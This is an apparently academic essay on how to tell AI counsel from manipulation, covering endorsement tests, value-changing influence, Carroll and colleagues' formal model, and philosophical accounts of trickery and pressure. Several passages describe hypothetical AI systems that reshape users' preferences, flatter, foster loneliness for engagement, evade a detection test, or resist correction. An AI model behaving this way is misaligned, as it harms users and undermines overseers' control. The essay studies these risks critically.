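Order is only one of the things left open. The patient could reflect alone or with her family, and for a week or a year. She could be calm or frightened, since Tarsney's conditions don't mention her mood. David Enoch has argued that philosophers who think a person's desires make things good for her have no good reason to idealize those desires. We put fresh batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Sobel answers that the purpose of information is clear: it gives the person an accurate idea of what each option would be like. That seems right, and it explains why the patient should see the figures, but not whether she should discuss them with her family.

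We might let the patient choose the procedure herself, but she may be unsure, and then we would need a procedure for settling that. Asking a reflective version of her doesn't help much either, since a version who formed her views on a month-long retreat will probably recommend the retreat. Crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament, in which many simulated versions of a person, informed at different times and in different ways, vote and bargain. They admit that the wrong selection of members could produce "a vote by the mad", so somebody would have to choose them carefully.

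These arguments seem to limit the test's scope more than they refute it. Sensible procedures for working out what a person would endorse will usually give the same result for choices that depend on facts, such as whether a policy covers floods, but will often give different results for choices about what sort of life to lead.

### An adviser who is a stranger

Even if there is a fact about what a person's informed self would endorse, it may not matter to the person as she actually is. A standard for whether somebody has led her astray should connect with what she cares about. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind all desire-based theories is that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. But to understand her options fully, her informed self may need feelings and interests that she lacks, and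 may therefore want quite different things for her. If so, leading her away from what her informed self would choose for her isn't necessarily leading her astray.

Rosati's example is a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to empathise with them to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, but the person herself may have no empathy and so may be unmoved by the adviser's wishes. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to. In Sobel's more extreme case, an adviser used to perfect knowledge might decide that her limited counterpart would be better off dead, much as someone might despair of life after a severe brain injury.

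The best reply is to keep the adviser close to the actual person. On Norlin's reading, Rosati accepts that we can learn about a person's good from what that person cares about when free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. The person in Tarsney's conditions isn't much further from the actual person than that, since she has the same temperament and reasoning habits and has done a lot of reading. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, adds that a person's ideals can count among her present motivations, so an adviser who speaks for the kind of person she hopes to become is not speaking for a stranger.

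In an example of Zhuang's, a man called David is miserable in a foreign city and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. An informed David might love music and want him to go, but the actual David may have no feeling for music, and Zhuang doubts that going would then be good for him. An evaluator would have to find out why he has no feeling for it. Sobel says that he himself might love pineapple if he tried it, and that his present lack of interest doesn't show that eating it wouldn't benefit him. Similarly, the informed David's advice is sound if the actual David would enjoy the festival once he got there, but not if he would first need the informed David's long education to enjoy it.

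This reply works better for small purchases than for religious conversion or parenthood, where the reading itself might change what the person cares about. An evaluator can limit the change by giving her less information, but then she will correct fewer of her mistakes.

### The conditional fallacy

In 1978 Robert Shope described the conditional fallacy, the mistake of explaining a feature of a situation by what would happen under certain conditions while overlooking that those conditions would change the feature. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, gives the standard example. Someone who is ignorant about a subject may have a good reason to look things up. On a simple theory, she has a reason to do something only if she would be motivated to do it when fully informed. But a fully informed person has nothing to look up, so the theory implies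 that the ignorant person has no reason to look things up.

A test of manipulation built this way would give perverse results. A chatbot that persuaded the woman who is about to buy a house to order a survey would count as manipulative, because she would not order one if she were informed, while a chatbot that talked her out of the survey would pass.

The adviser model solves most of this. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, explains it with a case that Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson. After a humiliating defeat, a squash player feels a furious urge to hit her opponent with the racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, she couldn't stop herself from hitting him. A rational adviser who knew this would tell her to leave the court and calm down. Tarsney adopted the adviser model for the same reason.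 In an earlier version of his paper, he asked what the idealized person would do in the actual person's position, but he changed this because the idealized person can have very different reasons from the actual one.

The change affects how researchers should collect evidence. A deliberative poll, one stand-in for semi-ideal judgment, typically records what participants themselves think once they are informed. On a question such as whether to get a second medical opinion, researchers would instead need to ask participants what they would advise someone who still lacked the information.

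Even an idealized adviser can give bad advice. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes a man whose strongest wish is to die if he ever becomes stupider than he was before. His adviser, A+, is a brilliant version of himself who shares the wish. A+ imagines being in the ordinary man's position as a terrible decline, so he wants the man to die, even though the man hasn't declined at all. One repair is to settle what the wish refers to before idealizing him, so that it concerns falling below the man's own actual level. Another is to have A+ give advice on the supposition that he is, and always has been, the ordinary man. The problem should rarely arise under Tarsney's conditions, which don't make anyone cleverer.

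Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, objects that the adviser model breaks the link between a person's reasons and what would motivate her. This is a serious objection to a theory of reasons, but a test of manipulation doesn't need that link. The adviser model creates a different problem for Tarsney, which came up earlier with NAGGING. The adviser has to take the actual circumstances as given, including a teenager who won't stop asking for a phone.

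Tubert's account of what the adviser should take as given doesn't remove the difficulty. She distinguishes desires that rest on other desires, such as wanting to catch a particular bus because it goes to the beach, from desires that don't, such as waking up with a longing for the beach. The adviser may correct the first kind, for example if the bus doesn't go there, but must accept the second. The parent's wish for a quiet evening is probably the second kind, so the adviser would have to accept it.

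### Berlin's objection

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin warned against dividing a person into a "real" self, which wants what is rational, and an everyday self, which is ignorant or weak. He accepted that forcing people to do what they would choose if they were wiser is sometimes justified. He objected to the further claim that they aren't being forced at all, because their real selves have already agreed. He called this a "monstrous impersonation" and thought it allowed rulers to ignore what people actually wanted while claiming to set them free.

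His argument can be applied to the endorsement test, which judges influence by what an imagined person would choose. Since she doesn't exist, someone else has to report her choice, and that person can slip in his own values or interests. He can then override what the actual person says she wants and deny that he has manipulated her.

AI makes this more pressing because one system could both predict what a user would endorse and persuade her to do it. Tarsney mentions 2018 research by Evans and colleagues on how AI could predict the results of long human reflection from a few careful judgments and many quick ones. Suppose a savings app uses such a predictor to decide which pension plan to push, and the predictor is right for 90% of a million users. The app then pushes 100,000 people towards a plan they wouldn't endorse. If one of them complains, the company can tell her she would agree if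 she thought about it longer. The errors may also be biased, because the company has an incentive to train a predictor that favours its most profitable plan.

Tarsney has a good reply to part of this. He lowered the standard from ideal to semi-ideal conditions so that such predictions could be checked. An auditor can give a sample of users the information and the time, and see what they endorse. An action can also pass the test and still be wrong. For example, an app that moves a user's money against her instructions wrongs her even if she would have endorsed the plan.

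The reply is weaker for an individual user in the middle of a conversation. The app can check its prediction about her only by giving her the information and letting her think, and then it can just ask her. So a persuader would rarely need to rely on the prediction and also be able to show that it was right. This suggests using the test to accuse persuaders, not to excuse them. An auditor could cite a user's informed judgment as evidence of manipulation, but a company couldn't cite a predicted judgment to dismiss her objection.

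### Two repairs

One way to deal with competing idealizations is to require that they agree. Influence would count as manipulative only if it led the person away from the choice she would endorse on every reasonable idealization. If she would have taken option O and the influence gets her to take option P, an evaluator lists the reasonable ways of informing her and letting her reflect, then checks whether she would rank O above P under each one.

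The fraudster who takes the pensioner's savings fails this test easily, and so does a chatbot that steers someone who needs flood cover towards a policy without it. When the idealizations disagree, as they do for the patient who reads her two reports in different orders, the repair as worded implies that the surgeon hasn't manipulated her. It seems better to call the case undecided. Otherwise persuaders would get the benefit of the doubt with the people whose considered views are easiest to sway. CHATBOT is probably undecided too, because the lonely user might endorse the long conversations after a month of reading alone but reject them after a month among friends.

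Someone also has to decide which idealizations are reasonable. If the list is too long, the person would endorse almost any influence under some odd procedure, and hardly any influence will count as manipulative. If it is too short, whoever drew it up has decided what the person really wants, which is what Berlin feared. And agreement among the idealized versions of the person doesn't help if they are all too unlike the actual person.

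Another repair is to use the test only to judge the direction in which a statement moves people. An evaluator can often tell that a statement moves people further from what they would endorse without knowing exactly what that is. Suppose a user gives a claim a probability of 0.5, and the evaluator knows only that she would settle somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9. A statement that lowers her probability to 0.4 moves her in the wrong direction wherever in that range she would settle.

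The direction of a belief change doesn't always determine whether it brings a person closer to her considered view. If she might settle on a credence anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, any change from 0.5 could be towards that view or away from it. A statement can also move her in the right direction but too far. A move from 0.5 to 0.95 shrinks the gap between her credence and her considered view from 0.40 to 0.05 if she would settle at 0.9, but widens it from 0.20 to 0.25 if she would settle at 0.7.

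The repair helps less with choices. When there are only two options, knowing the direction means knowing which option the person would endorse, so a patient whose endorsement depends on the order of reading is as hard a case as before. With three options, even knowing which one the person would endorse may not be enough. Suppose a shopper would endorse policy A, and a chatbot moves her from B, which excludes floods, to C, which covers them but makes her pay the first £5,000 of any claim. The evaluator still has to find out whether she would rank C above B.

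We can combine the repairs by checking the direction under each reasonable idealization. This gives firm verdicts on most fraud and much misleading advertising, where people's informed judgments are likely to agree. It gives no verdict on the surgeon's framing when the patient's judgment depends on what she reads first. A verdict there has to rest on something other than her endorsement, such as how the framing influences her judgment.

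## Influence that changes what a person wants

Influence can change a person's values as well as her decisions. The order in which the patient reads two reports may change her decision, but she starts from the same values either way.

Suppose a lawyer called Priya cares about her work above all else. Over a year of conversations, an AI assistant persuades her to leave her firm and join a farming community whose members own almost nothing. Two years later, she is glad she went. If she had known every fact about the community at the start, she would have said that such a life was a waste of her talents.

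Under Tarsney's test, the assistant manipulated Priya if it led her away from the choice she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. That choice depends on which values she judges by. If she uses the values she had as a lawyer, she would endorse staying at the firm, so the assistant manipulated her. If she uses the values she has now as a farmer, she would endorse leaving, so it didn't. More information won't settle which values to use, because her past and present selves could agree on all the facts and still disagree about what makes a life good.

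Her attitudes before and after also don't show how the assistant persuaded her. It might have argued fairly and urged her to visit the community before deciding, or it might have criticized her friends until she stopped calling them. In either case, she could have rejected the new life beforehand and endorsed it afterwards.

The philosopher L. A. Paul discussed choices like Priya's in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what she couldn't have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. Having a child is often both. In Paul's best-known example, you are offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and love it, but they say no human can understand what it's like. You can't judge the life from outside, and everyone who can describe it to you has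 been changed by the bite.

Semi-ideal conditions would give Priya a lot of this kind of testimony. Paul suggests that we can choose a transformative experience to discover who we would become, without claiming to know that we would like the result. That might help Priya decide, but it doesn't give an evaluator a baseline. Paul and Sunstein raised a similar problem for nudges in 2019. A common standard is that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgment, which is hard to apply if the nudge changes how they judge.

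### Earlier values and later values

Priya's earlier values are a natural baseline because the assistant hadn't yet affected them, but judged against them, every deep change of heart looks like a change for the worse. If a man grew up despising a neighbouring people and a friend talks him out of it, then by that standard the friend has led him away from what he would have endorsed.

An AI that serves only a person's earlier values can also stop those values from developing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical therapy chatbot that learns what a new user wants and then trains to satisfy those wants. If the user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if the user would have come to question those patterns without the chatbot.

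An AI that serves a person's earlier values may still change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but does nothing about it. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into writing. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it is still serving his original values.

Judging influence by the person's later values would respect the person who now has to live with the result. But influence can then produce its own endorsement, so perfectly successful brainwashing always passes the test. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and approves of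 how the assistant treated her.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, explains in *Optimisation in manipulating humans* why an AI might change what people want without ill will. If its task is to satisfy human preferences and it can change them, the easiest way may be to give people preferences that are easy to satisfy. He considers detecting this by varying the AI's goals slightly. If small variations lead the AI to give people very different values, the values are coming from the AI. But the AI could instead make people agree to whatever it suggests. This would be useful for almost any goal, so the AI would do it under every variation and the test would not detect it.

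### What the person would want if the AI had done nothing

Another baseline is what the person would have valued if the AI had not acted. Max Harms used it in his 2024 essay "Formal Faux Corrigibility", which tries to define an AI that people can always correct. His formula penalises any difference between this baseline and the values people have after the AI acts.

Harms calls the measure a stopgap. He admits that it discourages even a conversation about the history of philosophy if it might change someone's values in a way she would welcome on reflection. Steven Byrnes thinks the measure is worse than Harms allows. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he objects that plain facts can also change what a person wants.

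Harms replied that he meant the things a person values for their own sake, not the person's plans. The AI could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated the objection. Harms's distinction exempts ordinary information from the penalty, but not the philosophy conversation or the friend who talks a man out of his prejudice.

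This baseline also includes whatever other people would have done to the person. If a cult would have recruited Priya without the AI's involvement, an AI that helps her resist has moved her values away from the baseline. Harms has suggested comparing the AI's actions with a brief pause instead of a lifetime of inaction, so that the AI could help her build up defences. But then an AI that changes her values very slowly might never move them far from the baseline at any one step.

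### What the person would conclude with unlimited time

Byrnes also considers a baseline close to Tarsney's but without the time limit. The AI counsels a person if it moves her towards what an idealized copy of her would conclude after reflecting forever in good circumstances, and manipulates her if it moves her away from that conclusion. The philosophy conversation would then count as counsel, and the yes-men's influence as manipulation.

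Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but shares some of the earlier doubts about idealization. He also worries that an AI serving the copy might refuse correction from the actual person. Order matters here too, because Priya's copy must start reflecting as either a lawyer or a farmer and might never reach the other's view.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay describes another proposal, tentatively attributing it to the Alignment Research Center's theory team. For each action it could take, the AI considers the distant future self the person would become. It takes an action only if those future selves, taken together, approve of it. Suppose the AI could show someone an irresistible advertisement that makes her want a world full of paperclips. The future self who saw it would be delighted, but most of the others would be horrified, so the AI wouldn't show it.

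This prevents the AI from creating the only judge of its own action. But somebody has to decide how much each future self counts. In the commenter's example, one powerful experience would shift one unit of a person's concern from dogs to cats, and no experience would shift it back. If the selves with and without the experience count equally, the result is a half-unit shift. Any other weighting gives a different answer, and facts about cats and dogs don't determine which answer is right.

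### A formal model

Engineers often represent an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the AI acts, the world changes with some probability, and one fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. The AI influences the person if her reward functions over time differ from those she would have had if the AI had done nothing.

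In the paper's smallest example, an AI can show a user conspiracy content or do nothing. In his natural state, the user scores the content at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his natural state. For simplicity, we score inaction at 0 in both states.

Suppose the AI shows the content three times. If the user scores each step with the values he has at that moment, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than the 0 for doing nothing. The same three steps total −300 under his original values and +300 under his new ones. No policy is best under both sets of values, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

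The table shows how the AI would affect this user under each of eight objectives that designers could give it, if he starts in his natural state with three steps left.

| What the AI maximises | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward by his values at each moment | Shows the content | Rewards the AI for making him easier to please |
| Reward by his final values | Shows the content | Ignores all his earlier objections |
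| Reward by his initial values | Does nothing | Can lock those values in, or make him miserable, as with Derek |
| Reward by the values he would have had without the AI | Does nothing | Gives up on helping him improve those values |
| Reward by his values at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | Does nothing | Often allows little except inaction |
| Reward for the current step only | Does nothing | Makes the AI less capable and still allows some influence |
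| Reward by one set of values chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to make the choice |
| Reward under policies that none of his possible selves would rank below inaction | Does nothing | Often allows only inaction |

Systems that recommend videos often resemble the first row, because they earn reward for each click the user makes, based on what he wants at that moment. The assistant in CHATBOT has a similar incentive, so it might make its user lonelier if that makes him talk more. Training chatbots on human ratings is closer to the second row, because raters judge a response after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

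Shortening an AI's planning period doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues consider a person with two possible cognitive states who can't return to the original one after leaving it. They prove that if the AI can earn a higher average reward from the changed person than from the original, then maximising reward by her values at each moment will always lead it to change her, given a long enough planning period. If the change loses 1,000 points at first and then gains 2 points a day, the AI makes up the loss after 500 days. An AI that plans only a month ahead would not change her. But a short-sighted AI also has reason to offer clickbait, because it gets the click now and ignores the later loss of trust. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for that reason.

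Inaction looks attractive in the table because the content is bad. Now suppose the AI offers piano lessons that the user hates at first and comes to love. The scores could be the same, in which case every objective that protected him from conspiracy theories would also keep him from the piano. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence in their own example can also seem desirable if the story changes but the mathematics doesn't. The scores in the model therefore aren't enough to tell whether influence is legitimate.

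Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers can limit an AI to actions that all of a person's possible selves would agree are helpful, which will often mean it does nothing, or they can decide which changes are acceptable and risk being wrong. The examples are too simple to show how often either problem would arise in practice, but they show that every objective on the list can fail. The model also does not directly represent what a person thinks about being changed. Priya, for example, might mind losing her friends' company more than she minds leaving the law. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

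### Counsel, manipulation and free will

Byrnes doubts that anyone can draw a principled line between counsel and manipulation. On his account of how people ordinarily think, if someone lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the action back to the liar's will and treat you as his instrument. If you press it for your own reasons, we trace the action no further than your will. Byrnes argues that we can stop there only because we imagine that a person's will has no prior causes. But biology, circumstances and other people shape even our deepest desires, and once we admit that, he thinks, we lose the stopping point that separated counsel from manipulation.

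Byrnes observes that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. He jokes that there are books called *How to Win Friends and Influence People* but none called *How to Manipulate People into Liking You and Furthering Your Agenda*. He fears that an advanced AI would do the same, and could gradually shift people's values towards its own goals while classifying everything it did as helpful advice.

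The argument is strongest against the idea that influence is innocent if it leaves a person's "own" desires untouched. It is weaker against the whole distinction, because many philosophers think that people can act freely even though their desires have causes, and in some historical theories, autonomy depends on how a desire arose but doesn't require that it arose from nothing. In one commenter's account of deception, which doesn't mention free will, a speaker says something false or partial that predictably gives a listener false beliefs, and the listener then acts on them in a way that serves the speaker. That account seems right, but it covers only deception, and the assistant that persuaded Priya may not have given her any false beliefs.

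Another commenter suggested that a change in what a person wants is legitimate if it comes from a process the person would trust. The idea is based on a principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Suppose you learn that you will be 70% confident of something next year. If you trust the process that will get you there, you should be 70% confident now. You wouldn't defer to your future opinion if you expected to form it while drunk. Similarly, many people refuse heroin, although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate.

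For Priya, this means asking what she would have thought of the conversations rather than the farm. When she was a lawyer, she might have rejected the community but still trusted a year of fair argument to improve her judgment. She is unlikely to have trusted a year of isolation from her friends. This distinguishes the two versions of her story, which her opinion of the farm, earlier or later, could not do. But she might distrust a good process or trust a bad one, and the commenter expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values.

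Byrnes wants a definition precise enough to build into the motives of a very powerful AI, which would search for any gap in it. An evaluator checking a chatbot doesn't need as much precision. Several commenters pointed out that clear cases exist even if the boundary is vague, and that people can make the judgment calls. One proposed telling the AI not to do anything its user would consider manipulative and to report borderline cases. Another replied that an AI with some other aim, such as filling the world with pink ponies, might steer the user away from asking the question that would expose it.

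### Explaining hard truths without a stake in the conclusion

One way to avoid having to define manipulation is to build an AI that gives people relevant information but has no stake in what they conclude or end up wanting. Any change this caused in their values would be unintended. Byrnes finds this approach attractive, and it fits the intuition that a manipulator works towards an outcome in someone else's mind.

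But he thinks it would make the AI a bad teacher. He sees the most important use of advanced AI as discovering surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and explaining them to people. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and keeps trying new approaches until she understands. An AI would have a reason to do this only if it cared what people believed afterwards. It would then be working towards a particular state of mind, and beliefs are so closely connected to desires that it would also be shaping what people want.

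A commenter proposed a middle course, in which the AI tries to get people to understand the evidence and arguments but not to accept the conclusion. If someone fully understood an argument and still dismissed it, the AI would stop arguing. This seems the most promising reply, because an evaluator can partly check for understanding without relying on agreement, by asking the listener to restate the argument and answer questions about it. The proposal would also rule out Anna's conduct in SELECTION, because an AI that aimed only for Bob to understand would have mentioned the facts she withheld.

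The proposal still depends on the AI having the facts right. Another commenter noted that sincere conspiracy theorists also want people to understand, and see themselves just as Byrnes's ideal teacher would.

Armstrong had earlier raised a more general difficulty. An honest expert explaining something complicated has to simplify it, leave things out and choose what to emphasise. A manipulator does the same, and can do so while saying only true things. The only difference Armstrong could find is whether the listener ends up with a better understanding, and he thinks that judging this requires some human values. Rewarding an AI for producing understanding would also make the listener's state of mind its target, which was the original worry. He therefore doubts that anyone can specify manipulation separately from human values.

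Influence may be manipulative even when it improves a person's understanding. Suppose a diner thinks restaurant A deserves 6 out of 10 and restaurant B deserves 8, when they really deserve 3 and 5. A friend shows her accurate reviews of B alone. She lowers her rating of B to 5, which makes her beliefs more accurate overall, and then goes to A, the worse restaurant. If the friend planned this, it looks like manipulation.

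Armstrong suggests that designers could still ban certain extreme practices outright, even without a definition that covers every case. They could also try to give the AI values close to ours, since an AI that already wants roughly what we want has less reason to change us.

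## Definitions by how the influence works

Most philosophical definitions of manipulation are based on the means of influence. Comparing Priya's values before and after her year of conversations doesn't show whether the assistant argued fairly or turned her against her friends.

Many of these definitions start from the idea that manipulation bypasses reasoning. Taken literally, this fits subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it, where a message flashes up too briefly for the viewer to notice and she buys a Coke. Real subliminal messages are almost certainly much weaker than that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Everyday tactics don't stop people from reasoning either. Someone being guilt-tripped, for example, usually thinks about it a good deal. Philosophers have therefore looked for looser senses in which influence can bypass a person's judgment.

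### Hidden influence

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider influence hidden if the person isn't consciously aware of how it affects her and couldn't easily become aware of it.

The SURGERY case supports this definition. The patient knows that the surgeon is advising her, and she hears the 90% survival figure clearly. She doesn't notice that hearing it as a 10% death rate would have made her more reluctant, so she can't correct for the effect of the wording. The definition also covers gaslighting, in which someone makes a person doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on theirs.

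Nagging is an obvious problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, because a parent can see exactly what a teenager who keeps asking for a phone is doing. Guilt trips and peer pressure are usually just as visible. One reply is that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. Radim Belohrad argued in 2019 that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. That is true of Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend while planning to destroy him, but the teenager's intention is as plain as the tactic. Gregory Whitfield suggested in 2020 that manipulators need only be able to deny their intentions plausibly, but the teenager can't do that either. Hiding an intention is also often innocent, since, as Cohen points out, no general rule requires people to disclose their intentions to each other.

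Hidden influence seems to be one common form of manipulation, but not the only one. Someone who defines manipulation as hidden influence could say that nagging is merely annoying, but she would have to say the same about most guilt trips and peer pressure, and the definition would then exclude much of what people ordinarily call manipulation. A company could also comply with any rule based on this definition by being open about its tactics. For example, a subscription app could announce that it will send reminders until the user pays, and then send them.

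### Non-rational influence

Another approach defines manipulation as influence that works by something other than reasons, whether or not it is secret. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulating someone "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". NAGGING fits this definition well, since the teenager's tenth request contains no reason that was missing from the first.

Cohen gives another example, from research on asking favours. People in a queue for a photocopier are more willing to let someone go ahead if she gives a reason, and "because I have to make some copies" works as well as "because I'm in a rush". Everyone in the queue has to make copies, so the first explanation is true but only sounds like a reason to let her go ahead.

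But much harmless influence doesn't work by giving reasons. A graphic picture of what smoking does to the body may tell a smoker nothing new, but the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby has argued that such warnings aren't obviously manipulative. Parents who ask a child to imagine being the one who gets hit appeal to feeling at least as much as to fact. The job candidate in a good suit is a problem for this kind of definition too. Cohen extends the objection to speech in general, arguing that if tone of voice counts as bypassing reason, then all conversation is manipulation. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sarcastic remark, depending on how the speaker says it.

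We could also count feelings as reasons when they help a person understand her situation. A smoker who can recite the statistics but has never felt alarmed may grasp the danger better after seeing the picture. The health warning would then not count as manipulation, but we would need to know which appeals to feeling improve understanding and which distort it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this is close to the question the definition was meant to answer. In a more promising proposal from 2015, Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation consists in deliberately using non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse.

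### Trickery

A theory of what makes deliberation worse was already available. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares the manipulator to someone adjusting levers in another person's mind. There are three levers, and each has an ideal setting:

- Beliefs should be true, and the person should attend to those that are relevant to her situation.
- Desires should match what she believes she has most reason to do.
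- Emotions should suit the facts and draw her attention to what matters most.

Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's beliefs, desires or emotions further from these ideals. Lying is the simplest case, but the definition covers much more. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. Her partner Jack reminds her of this while they are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, because he can bully her more easily when she is anxious. What he says may be true and her anxiety may be reasonable, but her job has nothing to do with where they spend the holidays. Noggle also retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. The students had given him a desire to move towards the door, though he didn't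 believe he had any reason to do so.

On this account, a frightening picture in a health warning isn't manipulative if the smoker is less afraid than the danger warrants, because it moves her emotions closer to the ideal. The same picture would be manipulative if someone used it to make her terrified of a trivial risk.

Claudia Mills gave a similar account in 1995, in which a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Anne Barnhill's 2014 version adds that the influence is typically not in the person's self-interest.

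Supporters of trickery accounts disagree about whose ideals count. In 1996, Noggle held that they are the influencer's own, just as a lie is something the speaker believes to be false. Suppose a preacher sincerely believes that the world will end in June and frightens his followers into giving away their savings. On Noggle's account he isn't manipulating them, because he considers their terror appropriate. Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which the preacher may be manipulating them even though he is sincere. Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

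Whichever standard we choose, some cases seem to involve manipulation without any faulty state of mind. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents. They protest angrily, as he hoped, and their anger drives undecided voters to him. He has played on his opponents' emotions, but anger is a reasonable response to sexist remarks. Klenk also considers a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where students will notice it first. The manager wants them to eat better, and if they choose for a poor reason, that is at most a side effect.

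Cohen offers a subtler example. Gabby is indifferent between options A and D, but Daphne would benefit greatly from D and wants to make sure Gabby chooses it. Daphne gives her reasonable arguments for B, then for C once Gabby is used to B, and later for D. Gabby never reasons badly and is content with where she ends up, but Daphne has been steering her to serve Daphne's own interests. Noggle could reply that hiding the plan was a kind of trickery if it was relevant to Gabby's choice, because his ideal for belief includes attending to relevant facts and he counts deliberately omitting them as manipulative. But it isn't clear that the plan was relevant, since Gabby might have chosen D even if she had known about it.

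The definition may also cover too much. In another of Cohen's cases, a stranger asks a grumpy man whether the street leads to the market. The man knows that it does, but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He has deliberately given the stranger a false belief, which is enough for manipulation on Noggle's account. Cohen replies that the man isn't trying to work on the stranger's mind and only wants to be left alone. Cohen seems right about the ordinary meaning of "manipulation", but a theorist who wants one category for all attempts to mislead could still count the man's lie as manipulation.

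### Pressure short of coercion

Trickery accounts have the most difficulty with tactics like nagging and emotional blackmail. In Klenk's example, a husband who cooks badly tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats his food. If he means it, she may have no false belief or inappropriate emotion.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King had considered this kind of influence in their 1986 book on informed consent. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best option but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor hasn't persuaded the patient, but this isn't coercion either, because refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King count such cases as manipulation. This suggests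 a scale from rational persuasion to coercion, with manipulation in between. The teenager in NAGGING belongs somewhere in the middle.

The surgeon in SURGERY doesn't seem to belong on the scale, since the survival figure puts no pressure on the patient. This would trouble few supporters of the pressure account, because most of them claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

Cohen's main objection is that even when manipulation involves pressure, the amount of pressure doesn't separate it from coercion. He imagines a gang member in an alley who demands your shoes and threatens to beat you up, and a rich man who likes toying with people and offers you a million dollars for your shoes on the spot. You might find the offer much harder to resist than the threat. Yet most people would call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative, and would regard only your agreement with the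 rich man as valid consent. The kind of pressure seems to matter as well as the amount. Context matters too, since "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" might be a fair warning about what will happen, an attempt to wear a partner down or an outright threat.

Joel Rudinow had already included both trickery and pressure in his 1978 definition of manipulation. On his definition, someone attempts to manipulate a person if he tries to influence her behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This covers both a liar and a teenager who exploits a parent's tendency to give in when tired, but it doesn't explain why one word should apply to both. "Manipulation" may simply cover two different things, but it makes sense to look for a common feature before concluding this.

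### The Mistake Account

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle proposed that trickery and pressure both work by getting someone to make a mistake. He calls this the Mistake Account of manipulation. Trickery gets her to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind. Pressure gets her to act against her better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will.

NAGGING shows how this is supposed to work. Suppose the parent thinks that, leaving the nagging aside, buying the phone would be 10 points worse than refusing, and that enduring the rest of the nagging would make refusing 4 points worse. Refusing is still better by 6 points. If the parent buys the phone anyway because the next request is unbearable in the moment, the parent has made a weak-willed choice, and the teenager has manipulated the parent into it.

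Now suppose the teenager is more determined, and the rest of the nagging would subtract 15 points. Buying the phone is now better by 5, so a parent who buys it isn't making a mistake. The Mistake Account therefore seems to imply that this teenager isn't manipulating the parent. Noggle could say that such strong pressure is closer to coercion, but "coercion" seems like the wrong word for repeatedly asking for a phone. The endorsement test has a similar problem with a parent who wants a quiet evening.

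Cohen makes this objection with an example about a different family. One parent wants to go camping and the other doesn't. During the discussion, the first parent asks the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. The second parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them. The first parent seems to have manipulated the second through pressure, even though the second chose sensibly.

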